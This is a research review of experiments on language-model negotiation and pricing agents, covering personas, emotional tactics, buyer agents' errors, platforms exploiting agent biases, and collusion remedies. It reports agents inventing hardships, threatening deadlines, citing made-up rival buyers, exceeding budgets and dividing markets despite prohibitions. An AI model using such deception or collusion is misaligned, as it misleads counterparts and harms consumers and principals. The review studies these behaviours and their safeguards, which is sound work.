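In the lease and job negotiations, warm agents obtained worse terms but closed enough extra deals to earn more points overall. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at completed deals, warm agents no longer created significantly more value for the two sides together. Dominant agents, whose instructions stressed assertiveness, obtained more in the deals they closed. On this evidence, a buyer benefits from facing a warm seller's agent, because the buyer is more likely to get a deal and keeps more of the surplus.

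The entrants chose their own instructions, so people who wrote warm ones may also have planned concessions differently. Vaccaro and Curhan propose avoiding this problem by setting an agent's warmth and dominance separately and holding them steady. Researchers could then test combinations that people find hard to sustain, such as high warmth with high dominance, and pair agents of each style with agents of every other style. They acknowledge that a step from 60 to 70 on a warmth scale may not change behavior as much as a step from 70 to 80, and that different models may express the same setting differently.

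### Personas for model sellers

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, gave agents fixed personas and had them bargain over one item for up to ten turns. The seller's reservation price was 40 and the buyer's was 60. Six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played 1,737 rounds. The surplus shares below are calculated from the average prices, which count each draw as 50.

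| Persona | Average price as seller | Seller's surplus share | Average price as buyer | Buyer's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 0.80 | 46.38 | 0.68 |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 0.75 | 47.04 | 0.65 |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 0.58 | 49.04 | 0.55 |
| None | 47.54 | 0.38 | 50.99 | 0.45 |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 0.38 | 46.74 | 0.66 |
| Cooperative | 43.88 | 0.19 | 52.39 | 0.38 |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 0.18 | 52.33 | 0.38 |

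A competitive seller obtained about four times as much of the surplus as a cooperative one. The cunning persona, which could exaggerate and mislead, did no better than the competitive one, which relied on pressure and high opening prices. Pleading hardship helped buyers a great deal but did nothing for sellers. The prompts may explain this difference, since the desperate seller in the published example had instructions to plead for a lower price, which only a buyer would want.

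Some of the models were too weak for the size of these differences to mean much. Gemini 1.5 Flash sold at an average price of 40.07, practically its cost, so it must have sold below cost in some rounds. When sellers did better than an even split, the price averaged 59.5, almost exactly the buyer's limit. Evidently, many rounds ended with one side gaining nothing from the trade or taking a loss.

### Emotions for model sellers

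Luca and colleagues gave each buyer and seller one of five emotions, or none, instead of a persona. Each of five models played both sides over 350 consumer products. The results for sellers are averages over the models and the buyers' emotions.

| Seller's emotion | Deals closed | Markup over wholesale cost in those deals | Markup per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 18.0% | 10.7% | 1.9% |
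| None | 12.3% | 12.8% | 1.6% |
| Sadness | 11.4% | 13.0% | 1.5% |
| Happiness | 10.3% | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| Fear | 9.6% | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| Anger | 5.9% | 17.8% | 1.1% |

The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies the two before it and counts failed negotiations as zero. Deal rates are low partly because half of the buyers had budgets below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal with them was possible.

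Happy sellers did about as well as surprised sellers, making fewer sales but at higher markups. Angry sellers' high markup is misleading because it covers only the few buyers who stayed to make a deal.

Happy sellers' success may have little to do with cheerfulness, because their prompt asked for a cooperative tone "while aiming for strong margins" and so also told them what to bargain for. They lowered their price by about 4 per cent of the retail price per round, compared with 12 per cent for angry sellers. Deal rates were similar when the prompt only named the emotion, which suggests that the label alone affects whether agents reach a deal, but it is still unclear whether the label also affects the markup.

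The buyer's emotion had a larger effect on whether the two sides agreed. Happy buyers closed 28.9 per cent of negotiations and angry buyers 0.4 per cent. Among buyers who reached a deal, fearful ones got 17.4 per cent off the retail price and happy ones 10.1 per cent. A seller that recognized a happy buyer could therefore expect to close a deal with a smaller discount. Luca and colleagues did not test this, because each seller's emotion stayed the same whatever the buyer wrote. The persona experiment has the same limitation, so both show a tactic's average effect but not what a seller gains by choosing it for a particular buyer.

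### Emotional tactics that evolve

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the full loop, although the buyer was the agent that adapted. The buyer's policy is a table of probabilities for moving between seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness and neutrality. If the buyer is sad, for example, the table might give it a 60 per cent chance of staying sad in the next message and a 30 per cent chance of turning happy. The program draws the next emotion and adds it to the buyer's prompt.

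The search starts with 20 random policies. Each one negotiates, and the program keeps the best, combines parts of others and makes random changes. After a successful deal, a policy's reward is proportional to

b / (1 + log e)

where b is the share of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost that the buyer saves, and e is the number of rounds. A failed negotiation earns nothing. The reward therefore favors low prices and quick deals, and it contains no penalty for lying.

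Long and colleagues tested the policies in 20 scenarios based on Craigslist listings, with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 as buyers and sellers. In all nine pairings of models, the evolved buyers saved more than buyers with a fixed emotion or no emotion. The evolved buyers also reached a deal in nearly all of their negotiations. In a separate check, savings rose from 11.4 per cent after one generation to 41.7 per cent after five.

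The best fixed emotion depended on the seller's model. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to anger and disgust, while DeepSeek sellers conceded more to sadness and fear. Gemini sellers hardly reacted to any fixed emotion, but they still conceded more to the evolved policies. An agent that could tell which model it faced could choose its emotions to suit that model, as a salesperson adapts a pitch to the type of customer. Long and colleagues tested each policy on the same opponents it had evolved against, so it is uncertain how well a policy would work on an unfamiliar one.

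The policy adapts mainly between negotiations. Within a negotiation, it draws the buyer's next emotion using the buyer's previous emotion but not the seller's reply. The language model still reads that reply when it writes the message, so the reply can affect the wording but not the choice of emotion.

In the published dialogues, a buyer haggling over a chandelier writes that it would have to skip meals, and one buying a car says that medical bills have taken its savings. The prompt had told buyers to use "emotional tactics to influence seller", but the models supplied the specific hardships, which nothing in the published product details or price instructions supports.

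Long and colleagues also report that sellers learned to manipulate through the same optimization, such as by threatening to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. They discuss lying about "another interested buyer" as a rational way to raise the price. Learning by sellers does not fit their design, in which only buyers evolved and sellers were fixed controls. The tactics more plausibly came from sales talk in the models' training data, combined with an instruction in the sellers' prompt to get the highest possible price. If so, a seller's agent may use such tactics without special training.

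The experiment does not show how much worse they would become if sellers evolved too. A seller rewarded only for the final price would gain as much from inventing a rival buyer as from mentioning a real one, if the buyer's agent believed the claim.

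## How a buyer's agent is led to a worse deal

A buyer's agent can overpay by revealing how much the buyer would pay, by ending negotiations while the seller could still lower the price, or by choosing whichever product is listed first. This can happen even if the agent doesn't believe an invented rival or a sad story. These may simply be the agent's mistakes, but they become manipulation when a seller or platform learns to cause them.

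### Prices at the edge of the range

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and people negotiate the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000 or more, so a price of $230,000 would split the difference evenly. The researchers ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, using the same model on both sides, and took the human results from an earlier study.

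| Negotiators | Median price, free text | Median price, numbers only | Seller's surplus share, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 0.35 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0 |

The last column is calculated from the median prices. The model buyers' offers centred on $225,000, the lowest price the seller would take, while human buyers' offers centred near the middle of the range. With three of the models, sellers often disclosed their limit early, against their instructions. A buyer that knows the limit has little reason to offer more. But prices were the same or slightly lower when the two sides exchanged only numbers, so these disclosures don't fully explain the low prices.

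The prompts may partly explain why the buyers aimed for $225,000. Shah and colleagues print the buyer prompts for a later experiment, and these give $225,000 as the buyer's target price. If the first experiment used the same target, the buyers were following instructions. The low prices also benefited the buyers' principals at the expense of the sellers'.

Buyers' agents also did badly in the later experiment. The researchers varied each side's bargaining position. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from and was in no hurry. A weak buyer had small children, a cramped apartment and no other house to consider. Some prompts also described the house and listed three recent sales nearby.

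| Model on both sides | Strong buyer, with details | Weak buyer, with details | Strong buyer, no details | Weak buyer, no details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 | $231,000 | $235,000 |
| o4-mini | $235,000 | $233,800 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $230,000 | $233,800 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $227,500 | $225,000 |

With o4-mini and the details provided, the strong buyer paid slightly more than the weak one, when it should have paid less, and it paid the maximum allowed. The recent sales gave it a good argument for a lower price, since they suggest about $230,000 for a house of that size (interpolated between the two nearest in floor area). The details alone cannot have pushed prices up, because the first experiment also provided them and its prices were low. Changes in the prompt evidently moved these models' prices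 from one end of the range to the other, while bargaining power had little consistent effect.

Shah and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label the tactics in the conversations. Active listening and probing questions made up 30 per cent of the humans' tactics but less than 5 per cent of any model's, and it is hard to exploit the other side's position without asking about it.

### Holding out and giving way

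TERMS-Bench tested larger and newer models against the same simulated opponent. Zhang and colleagues found that each model had a bargaining style that hardly changed with the opponent's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 opened with demanding prices and conceded slowly. Doubao and Grok 4.20 also opened with demanding prices but conceded quickly. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, closed only 52 per cent of the deals that would have benefited both sides.

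When the models were selling and made the first offer, Doubao settled faster than GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 but got less of the surplus. Doubao averaged 2.1 rounds and got 0.55 of the surplus. GLM-5.1 averaged 5.0 rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.4, and both got at least 0.75.

An agent can get a better price by waiting, because in each round the opponent gives up a fraction of the distance between its last offer and its limit. Suppose a simulated seller asks 80, would accept 50 and concedes a fifth of the remaining distance each time. Its next offers are 74, 69.2 and about 65.4, so a buyer that accepts the first of these pays about 8.6 more than one that waits for the third. In the versions where the opponent reacts strongly to the agent, a large concession by the agent also makes the opponent's next concession smaller.

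Zhang and colleagues class GPT-5.4 as an "accepter", and it obtained only 0.535 of the surplus in the deals it made. But the label exaggerates how often it gave in. GPT-5.4 accepted the opponent's offer in about 32 per cent of the feasible negotiations, compared with 30 per cent for Kimi K2.6, which they do not class as an accepter, and 20 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 (calculated from the published outcome counts).

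Twelve of the 13 models obtained more of the surplus per deal as sellers than as buyers. The median difference was 0.037, and the difference for Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.136. The same models closed slightly fewer deals when selling. GLM-5.1, for example, closed every feasible deal as a buyer and 90 per cent as a seller. A buyer's agent that agrees more readily gets a worse price. The models may have learned from their training texts that sellers ask for a lot, or the permitted price range may have given sellers more room for a bold opening offer. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

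Better information about the opponent did not reliably fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave agents the best possible statistical estimate of the opponent's hidden traits, which agents normally had to guess. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed 1 per cent of the gap to the best possible strategy. A public price helped more. An agent that knows what an item usually costs has less need to read meaning into a friendly remark. In the main test, the models lost between 0.01 and 0.07 of the surplus to the opponent's informative wording, but the loss shrank for all 11 models retested with real products and their Amazon price histories.

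### What the buyer gives away

A budget can influence how hard a buyer's agent bargains, even though it is meant only as a ceiling. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Each buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. Buyers were prompted to get the lowest possible price and not to reveal their budget unless necessary.

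Buyers with generous budgets settled more readily and got smaller discounts on the same products. The seller did not have to discover the budget, because the budget changed how the buyer itself bargained. Part of this difference would appear even if all the buyers bargained equally well, because a buyer with a budget below the retail price can complete a purchase only at a discount. The fairest comparison would be between the two highest budgets, since both allow the buyer to pay full price.

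Some buyers exceeded their budgets or offered more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues also found negotiations that repeated without progress until they reached the 30-round limit.

In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Each unit costs 30 to make and retails for 60. The two sides can share an expected profit of about 2,160 when demand is high and 960 when it is low (calculated from the published parameters). A high-demand buyer might therefore want to pretend that demand is low, so that the seller expects a smaller payment.

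The models rarely tried to disguise their demand. When the buyer made the first offer, high-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6, so the offer usually revealed the buyer's level of demand. Liang and Xu classified the strategy in each turn and averaged the results for each negotiation. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones at a rate of 13.8 per cent. Low-demand buyers were classified as doing the same at a rate of 1.3 per cent, probably in error, since they had nothing to disguise.

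Honesty may have been the better choice, because a buyer that pretends to have low demand must also order as little as a low-demand buyer would. Suppose the seller always splits what it believes to be the surplus evenly. An honest high-demand buyer earns 1,080. If it pretends to have low demand and orders 40 units, it pays about 1,680, sells them all for 2,400 and earns 720 (calculated). Pretending in this way earns more than honesty only if an honest buyer would get less than a third of the surplus. That is most likely when the buyer is impatient and the seller is not, yet the models pretended least often when the buyer was impatient.

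A buyer's agent that mentions that its principal needs the goods by Friday may weaken its principal's position more than one that discloses how many it needs. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, expressed as discount factors. Buyers obtained 70.9 per cent of the surplus when they were patient and the seller was impatient, and 40.2 per cent when the positions were reversed. Patience affected the split far more than the level of demand or who made the first offer, though the choice of model could matter more. Both sides' patience changed at once, so the buyer's own hurry accounts for only part of the 31-point difference.

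### When the seller has the stronger model

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the seller's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's model did. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount off the retail price varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models, compared with 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

A shopper with a weak agent therefore stands to lose more if the shop upgrades its agent than they would gain by upgrading their own. But both comparisons hold the weakest model fixed on one side, and a better buyer can gain little more from a seller that already concedes to everyone. Among six Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers.

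Liang and Xu found a milder version of the same asymmetry with two newer OpenAI models. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| Buyer | GPT-5-mini selling | GPT-5.2 selling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

On average, the buyer loses about 11 points when the seller is stronger and gains about 7 when the buyer is stronger (calculated). GPT-5.2 did well as a seller partly because it held out longer, for an average of 2.46 rounds when it sold to GPT-5-mini, compared with 2.03 when the roles were reversed.

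When the two models come from different companies, their general ability is a poor guide to how they split the gains. Liang and Xu also paired the leading models of three providers. The entries are again the buyer's share, some calculated from the sellers' shares.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 selling | Gemini 3 Pro selling | Qwen3-Max selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
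| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu emphasize that Qwen was a weak seller, but Qwen was also the most successful buyer against every seller. GPT-5.2 was a strong seller and the least successful buyer. A model can evidently be good in one role and poor in the other, so a shopper choosing an agent needs to know how well it buys, which a ranking of general intelligence does not show.

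Weak models also made purchases that lost money. With the same model on both sides, 36.2 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0 per cent of the older Qwen2.5-14B's ended in a contract on which one side could expect a loss. The seven models that can reason before they answer had rates at or near zero. In 109 of the 138 bad contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. The buyer's calculation is harder because a buyer has to estimate uncertain sales, while a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs. Newer models rarely make this kind of error, but they still divide the surplus unevenly.

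Stronger models have also had an advantage in trades of real goods. Liang and Xu describe *Project Deal*, a demonstration in which Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings without a person steering the negotiations. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less.

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Liang and Xu included human principals, so their experiments cannot show whether a person would notice having the weaker agent. A shopper would have little evidence of it, because they see a completed purchase, perhaps at a discount, but not the price that another model would have obtained. A firm that buys the same part from hundreds of suppliers could try two agents and compare the results, but a household that buys one car every ten years makes too few purchases to do this.

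### The top of the list and the first reply

An agent that pays listed prices can still cost its principal money by choosing badly. Affonso summarizes two experiments on how agents choose. In the ACES benchmark, agents picked one of eight products. Claude Sonnet 4 picked from the top half of the listings 77 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed similar patterns. The preference remained when the agents received plain text instead of a visual page. In Magentic Marketplace, agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, which, according to Affonso, made response speed 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a seller as quality.

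People also favor the top of a page, but they differ in how much, whereas copies of one model respond in much the same way every time. If one copy picks a listing, the others probably will too, so a seller can find what works by trial and error without knowing anything about the agent's biases.

Favoring the top of the list does no harm if the best product is there, so an agent that always took the first result from an honest ranking would serve its buyer quite well. The harm from this bias depends on who orders the list and what they are paid for, which Affonso examines in a simulation.

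### A platform and six sellers

The simulated market has one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The products range in quality from 0.20 to 0.90 and in price from 0.32 to 0.49, and better products cost more. Consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, is 0.41 for the best product and −0.12 for the worst.

The agent gives each product a score:

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + B

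B is the sum of the biases that the listing triggers:

| Feature of the listing | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| First place | 0.40 |
| Any of the top three places | 0.90 |
| Last place | 0.15 |
| Badge such as "Top Pick" | 1.20 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.35 |
| Each of three levels of dressing up the description | up to 0.50 |
| A decoy, meaning an inferior option that makes the product look good | 0.40 |

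Embellishing a product's description has its full effect only where the listing is easy to see. Elsewhere, the effect is up to 70 per cent smaller. The same logit formula as in the pricing experiments converts each product's score, U, into its chance of being picked, which is proportional to e^U. If the worst product is in first place and the best is in fourth, with no badges or other extras, the worst scores −0.066 + 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.234 and the best scores −0.012. The agent is therefore about 3.5 times as likely to buy the worst product as the best one (calculated).

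The platform and the sellers learn by Q-learning, as Calvano's pricing programs did. The platform decides how much the ranking depends on sellers' bids rather than quality, which products get badges and whether to show decoys. Each seller decides how much to embellish its description and how much to bid. The platform earns a commission on the winning seller's bid and nothing for a satisfied customer. Affonso ran 100 trials of 20,000 rounds for each condition and measured the results over the last 40 per cent of the rounds.

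| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, plain descriptions) | 0.303 | – |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Consumers lost 37.1 per cent when both sides learned, compared with the 17.4 per cent they would have lost if the two effects simply added up. Affonso's explanation is that the platform decides which products get the positions where the agent's biases are strongest, and the sellers make those positions more effective. When bids influenced the ranking, the worst product's share of sales rose from 5.5 to 18.6 per cent.

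Affonso attributes the consumers' gain in the sellers-only condition to better sellers' larger margins, but in the published profit formula sellers pay for bids and not for dressing up a description. A simpler explanation is that dressing-up works best near the top of the list, where the platform always puts the best products in this condition, so consumers can gain even if every seller dresses up its description equally. If all six sellers used the maximum, consumer surplus would be about 0.34, close to the simulated result (this is a rough calculation that gives the top three places full visibility and the others the minimum).

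### How much the ranking matters

Affonso then fixed the weight of bids in the ranking and let only the sellers learn. At weights of 0, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67, the sellers' learning raised consumer surplus by 7 to 9 per cent. At a weight of 1, where bids alone decided the order, their learning lowered consumer surplus by 69.2 per cent. This loss was larger than in the main experiment, where the platform could choose other weights.

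Affonso describes the threshold as a switch that flips only when quality is abandoned completely. The results do not establish this, because Affonso tested no bid weights between 0.67 and 1. The harm could begin at 0.70 or at 0.99, and it could appear suddenly or gradually. A platform that gave bids nine-tenths of the weight would fall in the untested range.

Affonso also tested all 16 combinations of four biases. Position bias alone left consumers 29.4 per cent worse off, and badges alone 22.1 per cent. Decoys alone made almost no difference, and dressed-up descriptions alone left consumers 10.3 per cent better off. Affonso concludes that removing position bias would eliminate nearly 80 per cent of the harm, since 29.4 is 79 per cent of 37.1, but this doesn't follow because the effects overlap. If an agent had no position bias, a platform could still exploit badges, which cause most of the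 harm on their own.

### A formula in place of a shopper

Affonso simulated the purchases with a formula rather than a language model because the experiment needed millions of choices, and set the formula's parameters from published measurements. The position effects fit the ACES result reasonably well. When the products are equally good, the top three of six places get 73 per cent of the formula's choices (calculated). The value it gives a badge, however, comes from research on platform endorsements and consumers' choices, so it may be wrong for a language model.

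Product quality also has very little effect on the formula's score. Replacing the worst product with the best raises the score by about 0.05, while moving a product from fourth place to first raises it by 1.30. Without any biases, the agent would choose almost at random, and consumer surplus, calculated with the same weights, would be about 0.14. That is lower than the 0.191 that remained when the platform and the sellers both exploited the biases.

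In the baseline, an honest ranking and badge steer a nearly indifferent agent to the best product. The 37.1 per cent loss comes from steering the agent elsewhere, so the figure does not show how much consumers lose by using a biased agent instead of an unbiased one. A real agent that read descriptions carefully would depend less on the ranking, so the platform's honesty would make less difference to how well it chose.

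In Affonso's additional tests, tripling the weight on quality reduced the extra loss from joint learning from 19.7 to 10.6 points. When consumers overrode half of the agent's choices, the total loss was still 15.1 per cent. When the agent judged only quality and price, the extra loss was just 0.7 points. The direction of the result seems fairly robust within the model, but its size depends on parameters that nobody has checked against agents in a live market. The simulation also leaves out an earlier step, in which the platform decides which products the agent sees, and this could make the loss worse.

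### Why "collusion" is a doubtful name

Unlike colluding rivals, the platform and the sellers in Affonso's market do not give up short-term gains to keep their arrangement going. Affonso acknowledges this and argues that it makes the arrangement more stable, because no one is tempted to leave.

Unlike colluding rivals, the sellers don't profit from it either. According to Affonso, their profits fall when both sides learn, while the platform, which collects the proceeds, gains modestly. As in an advertising race, each seller keeps bidding because it would lose its place to a rival if it stopped.

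The platform and the sellers could react to one another in the simulation, although Affonso also writes that they do not. Before each choice, every program received data on how much the sellers had recently bid and embellished their descriptions, and it gave weight to future profits. The same two features allowed Calvano's programs to punish a price cut. But the extra loss also appeared with Exp3, a learning method that normally keeps no record of what others have done. This suggests that the programs did not need to respond to each other to produce the loss, and that consumers lost because the platform and the sellers could each profit from the same weakness in the agent.

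## Prevention, detection and the law

The simplest way to try to keep pricing agents from colluding is to tell them not to. Researchers tested this in three experiments. Prices collapsed in one and fell partway in another, but in the third the agents kept dividing the market almost as before.

### Telling agents not to collude

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested GPT-5-mini in the two-seller market, where the unit cost is 1 and the Nash price is 1.47. The researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion, without explaining how to do so, and ran each pairing five times.

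| Pair of sellers | Average price, usual prompt | Average price, told not to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one impatient | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Both patient, one without the rival's past prices | 2.09 | 1.44 |
| Both impatient | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Three of the four pairs ended with prices close to cost. At a price of 1.04, each seller earns about a tenth of its Nash profit, and either could more than triple its profit by raising its own price to about 1.33 (calculated). The agents seem to have treated the instruction as a reason to charge as little as possible, which is not how competing firms behave. A firm that noticed the lost profit would delete the instruction. The researchers also doubt that firms would add it, or that an authority could check whether they had.

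Garra gave DeepSeek-V3.1 a milder warning, that "this market is monitored by an antitrust regulator" and that sustained high prices might bring penalties. With P1, the prompt that stresses profitability, the average price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the Nash price. With P2, the prompt that mentions undercutting, sellers charged less than the Nash price even without the warning, and the warning raised their average slightly, from 1.40 to 1.45.

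Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used the two-firm, two-product market in which Lin and colleagues had found agents dividing the products between them. Their written prohibition specifically banned restricting output and "specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors", and in it they warned firms that someone might be monitoring them. They also tested a version with automatic penalties, and ran each version 90 times across six pairings of models. They scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialized in one product and how much one firm dominated each product.

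| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all pairings | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average score, two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The choice of model is unlikely to explain why a plain instruction worked in one experiment and a detailed prohibition failed in the other, because GPT-5-mini took part in both. It cut its prices by more than half in the first and divided the market more than before in the second.

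The differences between the markets are a more likely explanation. A seller that sets one price can obey the prohibition by lowering it, whereas a firm that has withdrawn from a product has to start making it again, at a higher cost than its rival's. The prohibition also told each firm to maximize its own profit, and sticking to the product it makes more cheaply looks like a way to do that. The outcome measures differ too, so a firm that made more of its own product would lower the price without improving its score. But total profit fell by only about 4 per cent under the prohibition, so buyers probably gained little. Nobody has tested the same wording in both markets, which would show how much each difference matters.

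### Penalties that reduce profit

In the version with penalties, a conventional program checked the firms' output after every round. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit (at least $200), and as a last resort suspended it for five rounds. A firm could regain good standing by spreading its production over both goods. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

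Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for such a system to deter collusion:

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability of a penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In Lin's market, a firm earns 1,800 a round when the two divide the products, 356 more than when they compete. A fine of 35 per cent takes 630 and deters a firm that expects it at least 57 per cent of the time. A fine of the whole profit deters at 20 per cent (calculated for a single round).

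The fines may not account for all of the improvement. Every round, the firms also received a notice of their status with advice such as to "diversify across commodities", and no version included the notices without the fines. The program also penalized the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so it rewarded firms for improving their score whether or not buyers benefited.

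Garra tested penalties on prices and kept them hidden from the agents. Each seller saw a profit figure from which a program had already deducted expected damages:

reported profit = profit − φ × X

X is a running total of the seller's past overcharges (the amount by which its price exceeded the Nash price, times its sales). The program added 15 per cent of each new overcharge to X and reduced X by a tenth every round. The detection probability φ rose with the average price over the last 25 rounds and with sudden price increases.

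Suppose both sellers stay at 1.80 and each earns 32.7 a round. X then builds up to about 20 and φ to 0.44, so the program deducts 8.8 and reports 23.9, barely more than the 22.3 they would earn at the Nash price. A smaller overcharge is still profitable, and the best shared price under this scheme is about 1.65, which leaves each seller 26.9 (all calculated from the published formula). In the experiment, P1 sellers averaged only 1.51. The penalty cut the gain from coordinating by more than half, which may have made undercutting relatively more attractive.

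A firm pays real damages years later and records them in accounts that its agent is never shown. A firm worried about a lawsuit could reproduce the experiment by deducting expected damages from the profit figures it gives its agent.

Adding a third seller that set its price at random between 1.43 and 1.52 had the largest effect in Garra's study. With P1, the two language-model sellers' average price fell by 0.41 to 1.33, below even that market's Nash price of 1.39. Ordinary competition explains only part of the fall, since a third seller lowers the Nash price by just 0.08. A seller that ignores its rivals cannot learn to avoid undercutting their high prices. Authorities cannot add such a seller to every market, but they can block a merger that would remove one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* suggests that authorities reviewing a merger should also check whether it would give the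 remaining firms' pricing agents the same objectives, since sellers with different time horizons coordinated less well. Garra's results come from seven runs per condition with one model, so the ranking of the remedies is provisional.

### Training an agent's preferences

Before any firm writes a prompt, a model's developer can also try to change how the model sets prices. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, first posted in July 2025, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o additional training on solved examples of simple economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. They trained a "rational" version on solutions that maximize the player's own payoff, and a "moral" version on solutions that also weigh what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then had each version set prices in a two-seller market.

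| Agent | Prompt that tends to produce collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the training | Highest, near the monopoly price | Slightly above the Nash price |
| Rational | Moderately above the Nash price | At the Nash price |
| Moral | Above the Nash price, but lowest of the three | Well below the Nash price |

Training lowered prices under both prompts and reduced the effect of their wording on price. The reason is less clear, because in theory two patient sellers who care only about profit should collude if they can. The rational agent may price lower because its training games ended after one exchange. In the prisoner's dilemma, it never cooperated with a player who had just cooperated, while the moral agent did so 89 per cent of the time.

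The moral agent's low prices are harder to explain, because cooperation between two sellers means keeping prices high. If both had to charge the same price, they would earn the most at the monopoly price. The low prices would make sense if the agent counted customers among "everyone", or if the model associates moral conduct with charging less. Either way, a firm has little reason to choose an agent that gives up profit it could earn lawfully. Developers would have to provide this remedy, and they would risk losing business customers to a rival whose model earns those customers more.

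### Designing the market

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* cites work by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) showing that platforms can destabilize collusion between pricing algorithms by steering customers toward cheaper sellers. If a better position on the platform raised an undercutter's profit by a fifth, the minimum discount factor that two sellers need to sustain the monopoly price would rise from about 0.40 to 0.58 (calculated, with other profits unchanged). Firms that reprice every day have higher discount factors than that, so a modest reward for undercutting may not be enough to destabilize collusion.

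For buyers' agents, the equivalent is to rank products by quality. In Affonso's simulation, the sellers' tricks did not harm consumers under such a ranking, but the platform earned its money from bids and so had a reason to abandon quality ranking.

Randomizing the order of a list would stop a platform from selling the top place, but it would also remove the guidance of an honest ranking. Affonso's shopping agent, which barely responds to quality, would then serve consumers even worse than it did when the platform and the sellers exploited it (calculated). Randomizing suits agents that can judge products but favor whatever comes first. A buyer's software could show such an agent the same list in several orders and accept a product only if the agent picks it repeatedly. This safeguard seems to be untested in shopping.

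Limiting what sellers know about each other makes price cuts harder to punish. Prices fell when researchers hid one seller's past prices from the other, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* treats this as support for restricting the exchange of data between competitors. But in most shops current prices are public, and customers need them to find the cheapest seller. Restricting firms' data about consumers could also leave those consumers worse off, according to research by Bimpikis and colleagues (2024) that the same paper cites. Rental records contain both kinds of data, which show what rival landlords charge and what tenants are willing to pay.

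### Safeguards for buyers' agents

A spending limit in the payment system holds no matter what a seller writes, because the agent cannot raise it. A limit in the prompt is weaker, since some buyer agents in experiments by Zhu and colleagues exceeded their budgets. Walmart plans to set its spending limits in the payment system. No experiment has measured how much money such limits save, and a $100 limit would not stop an agent from paying $95 for something worth $70 to the shopper.

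Buyers could also keep their reservation price from the agent. In the same experiments, agents with larger budgets settled for smaller discounts. A shopper willing to pay 100 might therefore tell the agent that its limit is 80, so that it cannot reveal the true limit, and let a separate program raise the figure only if no seller accepts. Some sellers, however, will leave before the limit rises. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect, because researchers have compared budgets of different sizes but have not compared agents that know the buyer's true budget with agents that don't.

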